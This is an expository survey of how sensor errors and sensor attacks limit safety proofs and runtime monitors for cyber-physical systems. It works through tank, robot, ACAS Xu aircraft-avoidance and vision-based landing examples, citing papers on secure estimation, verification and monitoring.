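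The improvement down the table depends on the errors being independent. If the gauge has one fixed but unknown error, 400 readings are no more informative than one. For linear sensors with normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues show that δ grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of readings. If the difference between the two states has no effect on any reading, δ remains 0 however many readings the rule collects.

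A controller can also run tests, such as opening the inlet briefly to see whether the gauge moves. The theorem allows for this if δ is the distance under the best possible testing strategy. Testing can help against an ordinary fault, since a gauge is stuck if it doesn't move after a known inflow. It helps less against a capable attacker. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) studies linear systems whose attacker knows the system and its state completely. It finds that monitors that inject test signals are no more powerful than monitors that only follow the readings over time, because the attacker can design an undetectable attack without knowing the test signal.

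### Acting safely without settling the question

None of this rules out operating a partly observed system safely. The theorem concerns actions that are safe in one possible state and unsafe in another, and Wan and colleagues list three ways to avoid depending on them.

Engineers can rule out the dangerous state at design time. Suppose the tank starts each day empty, each opening adds at most 3 litres, and the controller counts its own commands to allow no more than 33 openings a day. The tank then never holds more than 99 litres, whatever the gauge reads.

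If both states remain possible, the controller can choose an action that is safe in both. If the tank holds 96 or 98 litres, a shorter opening that adds 1 litre leaves 97 or 99, both safe. On the guideway, keeping vehicle 1 at station A is safe wherever vehicle 2 is. For the aircraft with two broken altimeters, the signal to pull up was better than any height reading because it did not depend on knowing the height.

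The controller may eventually have no such action left. After the short opening, another litre would bring the tank to 98 or 100, and 100 breaks the limit. The controller can then **hand over to a fallback**, a separate recovery mode that might shut the inlet and open a drain. The fallback has its own proof of safety, which must cover both 97 and 99 litres because the true level is still unknown at the handover.

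Wan and colleagues note that the list is complete only for designers who want safety in the worst case. Others may deliberately accept some risk, which they set by choosing α. Each option on the list also needs an assumption about the world to replace the information missing from the readings. For example, counting openings doesn't help if somebody left 20 litres in the tank overnight, and the fallback doesn't work if the drain is blocked.

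### When some of the sensors are false

Designers can also add sensors, but they then need to know how many can fail before the readings no longer determine the state. Their answer has to allow for deliberate attacks. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) recall earlier work with colleagues that showed how to falsify the speed measurements of anti-lock brakes so that drivers lose control.

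Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, use a linear model:

x(t + 1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x(t) is a list of numbers describing the state at time t, and y(t) is the list of readings. The matrix A determines how the state changes, and C determines what each sensor measures. The errors e(t) are exactly zero for sound sensors and can take any value for attacked ones. The attacker controls at most s sensors, and this set is assumed to stay the same throughout because taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation. The estimator is not given this set.

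In this field, a system is observable if correctly working sensors, read for long enough, determine its state. Lin and Wonham's observability is a different property. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that the readings determine the state despite s attacked sensors if and only if the system remains observable after losing any 2s sensors. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives the same condition.

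The number is 2s because there are two possible explanations to compare. Suppose two different states could both explain the readings, each with at most s false sensors. Then at most 2s sensors are false in at least one of the explanations. The remaining sensors are sound in both, so they would give the same readings in either state. The system is therefore not observable from these remaining sensors alone.

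Conversely, suppose that removing a certain set of 2s sensors leaves only sensors whose readings are the same in states x and x′. Split the removed sensors into two groups of s sensors each. If the state is x, the attacker makes the first group report what it would report in x′. If the state is x′, the attacker makes the second group report what it would report in x. Every sensor then gives the same reading in both cases, so the two histories are indistinguishable.

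If each of five sensors can determine the state alone, the system can tolerate two false ones, since removing any four still leaves one that determines the state. For example, if five gauges on a tank read 60, 60, 60, 97 and 97, and at most two are false, the level is 60. If four gauges read 60, 60, 97 and 97, and two may be false, either pair could be the false one. No system can tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors.

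A system may tolerate fewer false sensors when its sensors measure different things. Consider a car at constant speed with three position sensors and two speed sensors. A position sensor determines both position and speed after two readings, but a speed sensor never determines position. Removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, so the car can tolerate one false sensor. Removing four may leave only a speed sensor, so it cannot tolerate two. For example, if two position sensors read 100 metres and the third reads 200, the third could be false or the other two could be. If only speed matters for safety, any one of the five sensors is enough, and the car can tolerate two false ones. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows more generally that a noiseless system's safety monitor only needs the sensors left after the removals to determine the safety-relevant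 part of the state.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all pairs of matrices A and C tolerate attacks on just under half the sensors, the largest number possible. "Almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, but the matrices of designed systems often contain exact zeros, so these systems can be exceptions. The car is an exception because its position has no effect on a speed sensor.

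Computing the number for a given system is also hard. The straightforward method may have to check every subset of the sensors, 32 for five sensors and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Recovering the state by searching for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is hard in general too. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method based on convex optimisation, but it may correct fewer attacks than the full search.

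The theorem assumes that sound sensors are perfect. As *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes, the condition for exact recovery applies only when neither the sensors nor the process has any noise. For the tank, a weaker result is enough. Suppose it has five gauges, of which at least three are sound, meaning that they err by at most 2 litres, and the controller uses the middle of the five readings. If the middle reading were higher than every sound one, it and the two above it would all be false, but at most two can be. It cannot be lower than every sound reading for the same reason. It therefore equals a sound reading or lies between two of them, so it is also within 2 litres of the true level.

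The proof from the first section now works with the middle reading in place of r, and the tank stays under 100 litres even if two gauges stick. The sensing assumption has changed from "the gauge errs by at most 2 litres" to "at most two of the five gauges err by more than that". The new assumption is more likely to hold than the old one if the gauges fail for unrelated reasons, but five gauges of the same make in the same dirty liquid may all stick in the same week. At Buncefield three alarms depended on a single level reading, so one wrong reading could disable all three.

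## Proofs about controllers in a model of their surroundings

The tank proof is short partly because the water level changes only when the inlet opens. A vehicle keeps moving between its controller's decisions, so a proof that it never hits anything has to cover its motion as well as its program. The vehicle is a hybrid system, meaning one that combines step-by-step decisions with continuous motion.

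### A robot that has to stop in time

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a broad class of robot controllers avoids collisions. They used differential dynamic logic, which describes a robot and its surroundings together as one "hybrid program". Such a program can

- set a variable to a particular value, or to any value at all;
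- test a condition, and discard the run if the condition is false;
- let variables change continuously according to a differential equation;
- choose between subprograms, run them in sequence, or repeat them any number of times.

The formula F → [α]G means that if F holds at the start, G holds after every possible run of the program α. The continuous motion may end at any moment, so G must hold throughout, not only when the controller acts. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind. Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe AI for CPS* that engineers therefore build the proofs partly by hand, in a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. Mitsch and colleagues used its predecessor, KeYmaera, which carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants.

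The main invariant is that the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle is always greater than its stopping distance, which is v²/2b for a robot at speed v that brakes at rate b. At 2 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², the stopping distance is 2 metres. Suppose the robot brakes while it drives straight at the obstacle. The distance to the obstacle shrinks at rate v. The stopping distance also shrinks at rate v, because v falls at rate b, so the distance to the obstacle stays larger until the robot halts.

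The controller may speed up only if the invariant will still hold at its next decision. If it decides at least every ε seconds and accelerates at no more than A, the robot can travel up to εv + Aε²/2 before the next decision. Its speed can also rise by up to Aε, which lengthens its stopping distance by up to A/b times the distance travelled. The extra margin needed is therefore (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

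All this assumes that the robot has its exact position. To drop that assumption, Mitsch and colleagues give the program two variables, the true position p and the measured position p̂. Before each decision, the program sets p̂ to any value at all and then tests whether

‖p̂ − p‖ ≤ Δ,

which means that the measured position is within Δ of the true one. The controller uses p̂, but the differential equation moves p, and the theorem's conclusion is about p:

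start conditions → [(measure; decide; move)\*] (v ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0),

where o is the position of an obstacle and the star means "repeat any number of times". The controller adds Δ to its margin. If Δ is 0.3 metres and the measured distance is more than 2.3 metres, the true distance is more than 2, which is enough to stop.

The table adds one allowance at a time for a robot at 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s².

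| The model also allows for | Measured distance needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond braking | 2.00 m |
| A position error of up to 0.3 m | 2.30 m |
| 0.05 s between decisions, with acceleration of up to 1 m/s² | 2.50 m |
| Obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s | 4.60 m |

With moving obstacles, the theorem guarantees only that the robot does not collide while the robot is moving. An obstacle may still run into it once it has stopped.

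This is a conditional guarantee about states, and its sensing assumption is a test in the hybrid program. If the position error is 0.5 metres, the test fails and the logic discards the run, so the theorem does not cover it. With that error, a real robot that starts braking at a measured distance of 2.3 metres would have only 1.8 metres left and would hit the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

Other sensing assumptions are harder to spot. A separate theorem allows for errors in measured speed by having the controller plan for the highest speed consistent with the measurement. If the robot measures 2 m/s and may be off by 0.1, it plans for 2.1, which needs 2.205 metres to brake. But in the program, the robot can still detect exactly when it has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a robot should be able to do this, which is reasonable for most wheels on most floors. The position theorem also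 treats the obstacle's location as exact. Mitsch and colleagues leave errors in measuring the distance to obstacles to future work and expect them to be easier to handle.

Sensors cover only part of the surroundings, so some obstacles do not appear in the readings. Mitsch and colleagues handle this by changing the specification. The robot must be able to stop within the area it could observe when it chose its path, and the specification covers only obstacles that were visible then. The theorem therefore remains true even if a cart hits the moving robot from its blind side. This weaker guarantee matches what the sensors can detect, but anyone who reads only "proved safe" will expect a stronger one.

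*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the same logic, with KeYmaera X, to a controller from Autoware, an open-source driving system. The paper's differential equation for the vehicle implicitly treats the input signal as constant. Both this project and that of Mitsch and colleagues add monitors that compare the running system with the model, because a proof cannot check whether the two match. According to the survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), the most significant barrier to certification is ensuring that the formal model agrees with the assumptions made earlier in a design.

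### Five numbers about another aircraft

The robot's controller is a short list of rules. When a controller is a neural network, even its response to a given reading is hard to predict, and much of the research has tried to prove properties of that response alone.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system under development that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the "intruder". Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because certified aircraft computers have little memory, researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. That network takes five numbers as input and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and a weak or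 strong turn to the left or right. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program of the same name that can prove properties of such networks. Each of a network's 300 hidden units computes max(0, x), so it either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every unit's mode is fixed, the whole network is linear and a standard method, the simplex algorithm, can search it. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes. Reluplex starts the search without fixing the modes and repairs units whose outputs do not match their inputs. It splits the problem into two cases only where repairs keep failing. To prove a property, it searches for an input that violates it and establishes that none exists. (The program used rounded arithmetic, and the paper leaves a version with fully guaranteed results to future work.)

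One of its properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. The formal version restricts the five inputs as follows.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to one's own | at least 3.10 radians, almost exactly opposite |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
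| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The property is that "clear of conflict" does not get the best score for any input in these ranges. Reluplex proved it for 42 of the networks in just under eight hours of computing.

The theorem covers the network's inputs and scores, but not what happens to the aircraft. The two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so even from 1,800 feet apart they are within 500 feet of each other after about 0.7 seconds. The strongest advice turns an aircraft by only 3 degrees per second. The proof rules out one kind of bad advice, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will come within 500 feet of each other whichever advice the network gives.

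### The same networks in flight

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the aircraft stay apart. Their specification restricts the state by forbidding a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The proof therefore has to cover the closed loop, in which the advice turns the aircraft, the turn changes the five inputs, and a network runs again a second later.

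They worked backwards from the collisions.

1. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.3 million small sets of positions, speeds and headings.
2. For each set and each piece of advice, they computed exactly which states could have led there from one second earlier.
3. They kept the states in which the network really gives that advice. To make this feasible, they added a step that rounds the state before the network receives it, so that a finite number of runs covers every case.
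4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until either no earlier states remained, which proves that set of collisions unreachable, or they arrived at aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

The search found complete paths from a safe start to a near-collision, usually within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these starts on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

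The premises were generous to the system:

- the sensors have no noise;
- the aircraft follows all advice at once and exactly;
- the intruder flies straight at a constant speed;
- the aircraft's own speed is constant too.

A near-collision under perfect sensing is strong evidence against the system, because sensor errors cannot have caused it. Earlier simulations that included sensing and control errors had put the chance of a near-collision at about 1 in 10,000, but they could not separate the effect of those errors from faults in the system itself. A proof of safety under perfect sensing gives much less assurance, because no real sensor is perfect.

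Bak and Tran also obtained such a proof for aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took about 32 minutes and covers only the version that rounds its inputs. It also checks the distance only once a second, though they describe how to extend the method to the time in between. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original system again had a near-collision.

The backward search also found cases that testing missed. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude. No near-collision occurred in them when the controlled aircraft was flying faster than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

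Researchers are still working on both kinds of theorem. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which process images, and cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the technique could work for real-world networks. Those results are about inputs and outputs, so they are evidence that the method can handle a network's mathematics, but not evidence about collisions. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) aims to combine proofs about networks with proofs about the machines they control.

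*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports substantial progress on closed loops in which a network receives a few numbers, such as position and speed. Tools for this case follow whole sets of states through the controller and the motion, step by step. If they pass the true position and speed straight to the network, they rely on Bak and Tran's first premise too. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) instead treat the state the controller receives as uncertain and look for the worst case. A bound on that uncertainty then has the same role as the robot's 0.3 metres.

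### Pixels and scenes

A camera delivers thousands of numbers, none of which is a distance or a speed. The usual theorem about a network that processes images is a robustness property. It takes one image y₀ and states that

if |yᵢ − y₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then the output for y is within δ of the output for y₀.

If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white and ε is 0.03, the theorem covers every way of changing each pixel by up to 3% of the full range, including faint noise and some deliberate tampering. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), which verifies networks that locate key points in images, notes that such methods treat the network in isolation.

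Small changes in a scene can cause large changes in pixels. Suppose a white line one pixel wide crosses a black surface, and the camera turns slightly so that the line moves by one pixel. The pixels it leaves change from 1 to 0 and the pixels it enters change from 0 to 1, so the new image is as far outside the bound of 0.03 as an image can be.

An important change in the scene can also make only a small change in the image. A distant aircraft might darken one pixel of a grey sky by 0.02. If y₀ is the image of the empty sky, the theorem covers the image with the aircraft too, and guarantees that the network responds to both in nearly the same way, so the network cannot give a clear warning of the aircraft. A larger ε makes the theorem stronger, but the theorem can then cover more scenes to which the network should respond differently.

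A theorem about the scene therefore needs a premise about how states produce images. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) derives this premise from a three-dimensional model of a place, made of coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. Given a range of camera movements, such as a sideways shift of up to 10 centimetres, it computes a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. If a network behaves acceptably on all images within those bounds, it does so for every camera position in the range. The bounds can also support statements such as "no object is visible while the camera pans through this angle". They hold for the model and apply to a real room only if the model still matches it, so they do not cover a chair added after the scan.

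### A camera made of arithmetic

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) relates pixels to positions in a complete control loop, in which a network lands an aircraft using a camera. The paper models the runway as two parallel lines and the camera as an ideal pinhole, so geometry gives the exact image from any position.

Existing network verifiers cannot handle this geometry directly, because perspective involves dividing by distance and networks built from max(0, x) units can represent only functions made of flat pieces. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines fall in the image. In these coordinates, comparing the signs of a few linear expressions determines whether a line crosses the edge of a pixel. The units can make this comparison exactly, because two numbers a and b have the same sign when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and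 |x| is max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

The result is a second network whose weights come from geometry instead of training. It takes the aircraft's position and outputs the image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry place it in front of the controller, so the combined network N takes a position and outputs a command. From the equations of flight, they compute which commands U are safe in each region Ξ of positions. An ordinary verifier can then check that

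for every position ζ in Ξ, N(ζ) is in U.

The combined network still contains the pixels, but the theorem is only about positions and commands. Together with the equations of flight, the theorem guarantees that the aircraft avoids a certain unsafe combination of position and pitch.

The proof depends on a very simple model of the world. The images are 16 by 16 pixels, each either black or white. Even so, the camera network needs 17,408 units for each runway line, while the controller has 256. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 metres per second and always points towards the runway. The check of its path covers the next 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. The positions are divided into 4,096 regions, and the verifier took 76 seconds per region on average, or about 86 hours for all of them at that rate.

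Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their model cannot include image noise and that real scenes may not fit its flat pieces exactly. The linking premise is that the real camera delivers exactly the image that the geometry predicts. The robot proof tolerated 0.3 metres of error, but this proof allows no wrong pixels, so a patch of snow on one runway line, or a taxiway with its own lines, makes the premise false.

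In principle, pixel robustness could supply the missing tolerance. Let C(x) be the image that the camera model predicts in state x, and suppose that every pixel of the real image is within ε of C(x). If the network's command is safe for all such images in every state x, the proof covers a camera with noise of up to ε per pixel. The assumption about the camera now has the same form as "the gauge errs by at most 2 litres", and engineers can try to support it with measurements. The proof then covers a runway line that looks slightly grey, but still not one covered in snow.

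### Learned stand-ins for the camera

Most scenes are too complicated to model by hand with geometry. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* lists this as a main obstacle to closed-loop proofs, which require every part of the loop to be analyzable. Researchers therefore train a second network to generate images from states and replace the camera with it. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses geometry instead.

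The learned models differ in how many images they allow for one state. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the stand-in also receives a "latent", a set of extra numbers for variation in the image that the state does not determine. The proof bounds the images for every latent in a chosen set, then the commands the controller could give on those images, and then the states that could follow. The theorem is about the states of a loop that contains the stand-in, so it applies to the real vehicle only if the stand-in can produce whatever the camera delivers, or at least images that lead to the same commands.

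The 2025 paper removes the latent, so each state produces exactly one image. This avoids unrealistic image variation, which would loosen the bounds, but it makes the premise harder to satisfy, because real images also vary with factors that the state does not include. The training puts extra weight on the important parts of the image and on whether the controller gives the same command for the artificial image as for the real one.

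Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that researchers have tested approximate models of perception only on samples and have no formal guarantee that the models match the camera. A larger sample gives better evidence for the conditions it includes. But if the state consists only of position and speed, a model without a latent variable has to produce the same image of a runway at noon and at dusk.

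## What a runtime monitor's verdict is about

A design-stage proof cannot show that snow now covers a runway line or that a gauge has begun to stick, so engineers often add a runtime monitor. This program watches the running system and reports whether a specification holds. It checks only the current run, which is much easier than checking every possible run. But like the controller, it works from sensor readings, so its verdict may be about the readings even when the specification seems to be about the world.

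### From a formula to a verdict

Many monitors use signal temporal logic, which combines conditions on measured quantities with operators for time. G[0,12] in front of a condition means that it holds at every step from now until 12 steps later, and F[0,3] means that it holds at least once between now and 3 steps later. Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals*, give an example from the Italian region of Lombardy, where the authorities must act when nitrogen dioxide in the air exceeds 400 micrograms per cubic metre for more than three hours. The requirement on the air is

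F[0,3 hours] (NO₂ < 400).

A monitor evaluates the condition at each hour and then combines the results. For F, the condition only has to hold at one of the hours the formula covers. The monitor may have to wait until three o'clock to give its verdict for noon, because the formula also covers the hours after noon. The table shows invented readings from one station, judged first as they stand and then with an allowance for errors of up to 10.

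| Time | Reading | Under 400, going by the reading | Under 400, with errors of up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 415 | No | No (405–425) |
| 13:00 | 420 | No | No (410–430) |
| 14:00 | 412 | No | No (402–422) |
| 15:00 | 395 | Yes | Unknown (385–405) |
| Verdict | | Satisfied | Unknown |

According to the readings, nobody needs to act. But the true level at 15:00 may have been 402, in which case the level was over the limit at every sample. The verdict "satisfied" would then be correct about the readings but wrong about the air. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues observe in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) that almost all earlier monitoring algorithms for this logic treat the readings as the true values.

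Visconti and colleagues are an exception. They replace each reading with an interval and give each condition the value 1 if it holds throughout the interval, −1 if it fails throughout and 0 ("unknown") otherwise. F takes the largest of the hourly values and G the smallest. In the table the values are −1, −1, −1 and 0, so F gives 0. These verdicts are about the air, as long as no reading is off by more than 10.

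### Every history that fits the readings

The interval method treats the error in each reading as unrelated to the others. Finkbeiner and colleagues argue that this throws information away, because errors from the same sensor usually have something in common. They split the error into an offset o, which is unknown but stays the same throughout, and noise e(t), which varies freely from one reading to the next:

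m(t) = x(t) + o + e(t), with |o| ≤ ε and |e(t)| ≤ δ.

Here m(t) is the reading and x(t) the true value. A history of true values is possible if some offset and some noise within these limits would turn it into exactly the readings received. Finkbeiner and colleagues define a good monitor in terms of the set of all possible histories:

- A monitor is *sound* if it reports "true" only when the formula holds in every possible history, and "false" only when it fails in every one.
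- It is *conclusive* if it reports "inconclusive" only when the formula holds in some possible histories and fails in others.
- It is *exact* if it is sound and conclusive and always delivers some verdict.

A monitor that always reports "inconclusive" is sound but useless, which is why the second condition matters.

In their main example, a quantity must stay between 2 and 5, and readings may be off by up to 0.5 from offset and another 0.5 from noise (ε = δ = 0.5). Suppose one reading is 5.7 and a later one is 1.6. The interval method allows true values of 4.7 to 6.7 for the first and 0.6 to 2.6 for the second. Each interval is only partly within the permitted range, so the verdict is "unknown".

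The split settles the matter:

1. If the true value behind 5.7 was at most 5, offset and noise together added at least 0.7. Noise can add at most 0.5, so the offset is at least 0.2.
2. If the true value behind 1.6 was at least 2, the two together took away at least 0.4. Noise can take away at most 0.5, so the offset is at most 0.1.
3. No offset is both at least 0.2 and at most 0.1, so at least one of the true values was outside the range.

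The monitor can report a violation without determining which reading it belongs to. In general, two values within the range differ by at most 3, so their readings can differ by at most 4 under the split, against 5 with unrelated errors. (The paper prints 2.6 as the second reading. That does not give a contradiction, because an offset of 0.3, with noise of 0.5 in the first reading and none in the second, puts both true values within the range.)

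*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) applies the same principle to a missing reading. Its monitor adds up the last three values of a computer's load, and the total must not exceed 15. The first value, u, never arrives, but it must lie between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7. To update its total, the monitor adds the newest value and subtracts the one that drops out, which gives (u + 4 + 5) + 7 − u = 16, a violation. Interval arithmetic treats the two u's as unrelated, so it computes a total between 12 and 20 and cannot determine whether the load exceeded the limit.

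Finkbeiner and colleagues use a constraint solver to determine the verdict. It searches for a possible history in which the formula holds, then for one in which it fails. If only one search succeeds, the verdict is definite. The problem is NP-complete, so some cases may take very long, but one solver took 9.4 milliseconds on an example with five time steps.

In that example the monitor also has equations for how the state changes. Two quantities, x and y, rotate by an eighth of a turn at each step, with a disturbance of up to 0.1 in y, and y must stay at 0.2 or more for all five steps. Given two sensor readings of y, both 0.1, the monitor reports a violation. The equations guarantee a violation whatever the readings are, so the verdict is only as reliable as the equations. Four steps make half a turn, which reverses the sign of y. If y starts at 0.2 or more, then four steps later it is at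 most about 0.04, even with the disturbance.

The error limits also need justification. In the published reviews of *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, a referee asked about the two figures of 0.5, "How do we know these numbers?" The referee also asked whether the method would still be sound if they were guesses. The paper states that sensors' data sheets routinely give such limits, and it treats the data sheets as contracts between the manufacturer and the monitor's designer. All its conclusions depend on the sensor meeting that contract. A monitor with guessed limits is still sound by the paper's definition, but soundness relates its verdicts only to the histories possible under those limits, which may not include the true one.

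The more informative verdict also needs the stronger assumption. If the sensor's offset changes from +0.5 to −0.5 during warm-up, true values of 4.7 and 2.6 can produce the readings 5.7 and 1.6. No reading is off by more than 1, so the interval method's "unknown" is justified, while the other monitor reports a violation that didn't happen.

### What an observer can know

Bollig defines verdicts in terms of knowledge. An observer "knows" a statement if it is true in every model run that fits the observations so far. The verdict on a property is "true" if the observer knows that it holds, "false" if the observer knows that it does not, and "?" otherwise.

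Such knowledge can extend to the future. One of Bollig's systems sends the signal p for a while, then either r or e once, and then p forever. The signal e means that an error has occurred, and the monitored property is that no error ever occurs. The verdict is "?" until the first signal other than p. If that signal is r, the verdict becomes "true" for the whole endless run, because the model contains no run in which an error follows r. The monitor would give the same verdict for a real machine that can fail after sending r.

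With assumptions, a monitor can also reach verdicts about events that no sensor reports. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract example with two events, a and b. Here a can stand for a successful self-test and b for a hidden internal fault. The property is that a self-test succeeds within the first 10 hours and no fault occurs in the first 20 hours. Without assumptions, a monitor can never confirm this, because it receives no information about faults.

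Now assume that no fault occurs in the first hour or within ten hours after a successful self-test. Self-tests succeed at the start, between hours 6 and 7, and between hours 15 and 16. The first rules out faults until hour 10, the second until at least hour 16, and the third until at least hour 25. The monitor can therefore report "satisfied" at hour 16, four hours before the period ends, without having observed b.

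Cimatti and colleagues add a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that could not occur in any run the assumption allows. If the monitor could observe faults, a fault two hours after a successful self-test would produce this verdict. In the example, the monitor cannot observe faults, so the verdict would stay "satisfied". The fourth verdict exposes a false assumption only if the monitor's observations conflict with it.

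Readings can also change between the sensor and the monitor. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. Their logic describes channels that lose, swap, corrupt or repeat messages, and expresses which properties a monitor can still check reliably over each. Repeated messages don't affect the verdict on "the high-level alarm came on at some point", but they can make a count of inlet openings wrong. Swapped messages can make the verdict on "the inlet shut before the drain opened" wrong.

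### Checking readings against the proved model

A monitor can also test the assumptions of an existing proof. ModelPlex does this for systems proved safe in differential dynamic logic, the logic used in the robot proof. It uses the model in the proof to derive a program that checks whether the machine's behaviour fits that model, together with a proof that the check is correct.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a water tank with a maximum level m. The controller chooses a flow f at least every ε seconds, and the level then changes at exactly that rate. If r₀ is the previous reading, r₁ the current one and t the time between them, the derived check is

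- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − r₀)/ε, so the flow was one that the proof allows;
- r₁ = r₀ + f·t, so the level changed as the model predicts;
- r₀ ≥ 0, r₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

By the time a monitor detects that the safety condition "the level is at most m" has failed, the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex therefore checks each command before it reaches the valve and replaces a forbidden one with a fallback that the proof covers. After each step, it checks whether the level changed as expected. A third check predicts whether the next state could become unsafe if the real tank deviates from the model by up to a chosen amount. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible without some limit on this deviation.

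If the flow is known, this check would catch the stuck gauge from the first section very early. If a litre per second flows in for one second and the reading stays at 60, the second condition fails. The earlier tank model allowed an opening to add anything from nothing to 3 litres, so identical readings were always consistent with it. A more exact model detects more faults but also raises more false alarms if the real flow varies, so Mitsch and Platzer recommend some slack around the expected level.

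If a gauge always reads 5 litres too low, every pair of readings still fits the model and passes the checks. The error is the same in r₀ and r₁, so it cancels out of the second condition. In the first condition, it makes the tank seem to have 5 litres more room than it has. If m is 100, the controller can fill the tank until the gauge reads 100, when the tank holds 105 litres and has overflowed.

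In their later work on imperfect sensors, Mitsch and Platzer let readings differ from true values by up to Δ. At design time, engineers prove that the controller is safe for *every* true value within Δ of the reading. At runtime, the monitor checks that the model can connect *some* true value near the previous reading to some true value near the current one. If the sensor error is in fact at most Δ, the design proof covers the actual value. The theorems include this condition as an assumption of "non-faulty sensors", and Mitsch and Platzer expect other software to make it hold by comparing several sensors, detecting faults and correcting outliers.

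Checking only consecutive readings lets errors build up. Suppose another aircraft flies at a constant speed and the sensor should be within 0.1 of it, so two correct readings can differ by at most 0.2. The readings 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 pass this test because consecutive readings differ by 0.15. But they imply speeds of 0.4 to 0.6, 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.7 to 0.9, and no speed is in all three ranges. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a rolling estimate that keeps the overlap of the ranges so far, and it raises the alarm at the third reading.

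The rolling estimate catches drift in a quantity that should be constant. It does not catch a sensor that reads 0.3 too high from the start, because adding a constant error to a constant speed gives the same readings as a faster aircraft with an accurate sensor. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents ModelPlex as a way to transfer proofs rigorously from models to real systems. The transfer works for systems whose sensors stay within their limits, and the monitor can detect a breach of those limits when the readings conflict with the model. Somebody still has to check for a constant error with an independent measurement, such as a dipstick.

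### Monitors with a learned model

When engineers cannot write a model by hand, they can estimate one from data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this for cases such as an aircraft approaching a runway while vehicles cross it. The specification concerns the true positions of the aircraft and the vehicles, but the monitor receives only perceived positions. It outputs a risk, the probability of a violation within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if the risk is above a threshold.

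The underlying model is a hidden Markov model, which consists of states, the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the probability of each observation in each state. Because data never determine these probabilities exactly, Skurka and colleagues learn a range for each transition probability, which is wider for rarer transitions. Given the observations so far, the monitor computes the highest risk that any choice of probabilities within the ranges would produce.

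Skurka and colleagues compare their monitor with an ideal one, which uses the true probabilities and the same observations. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong about a particular run, since it has no access to the state. A monitor is *cautious* if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. They prove that their monitor is cautious if the true system lies within the learned ranges. The proof is short, because the highest risk over a set of models is at least the risk under any one of them.

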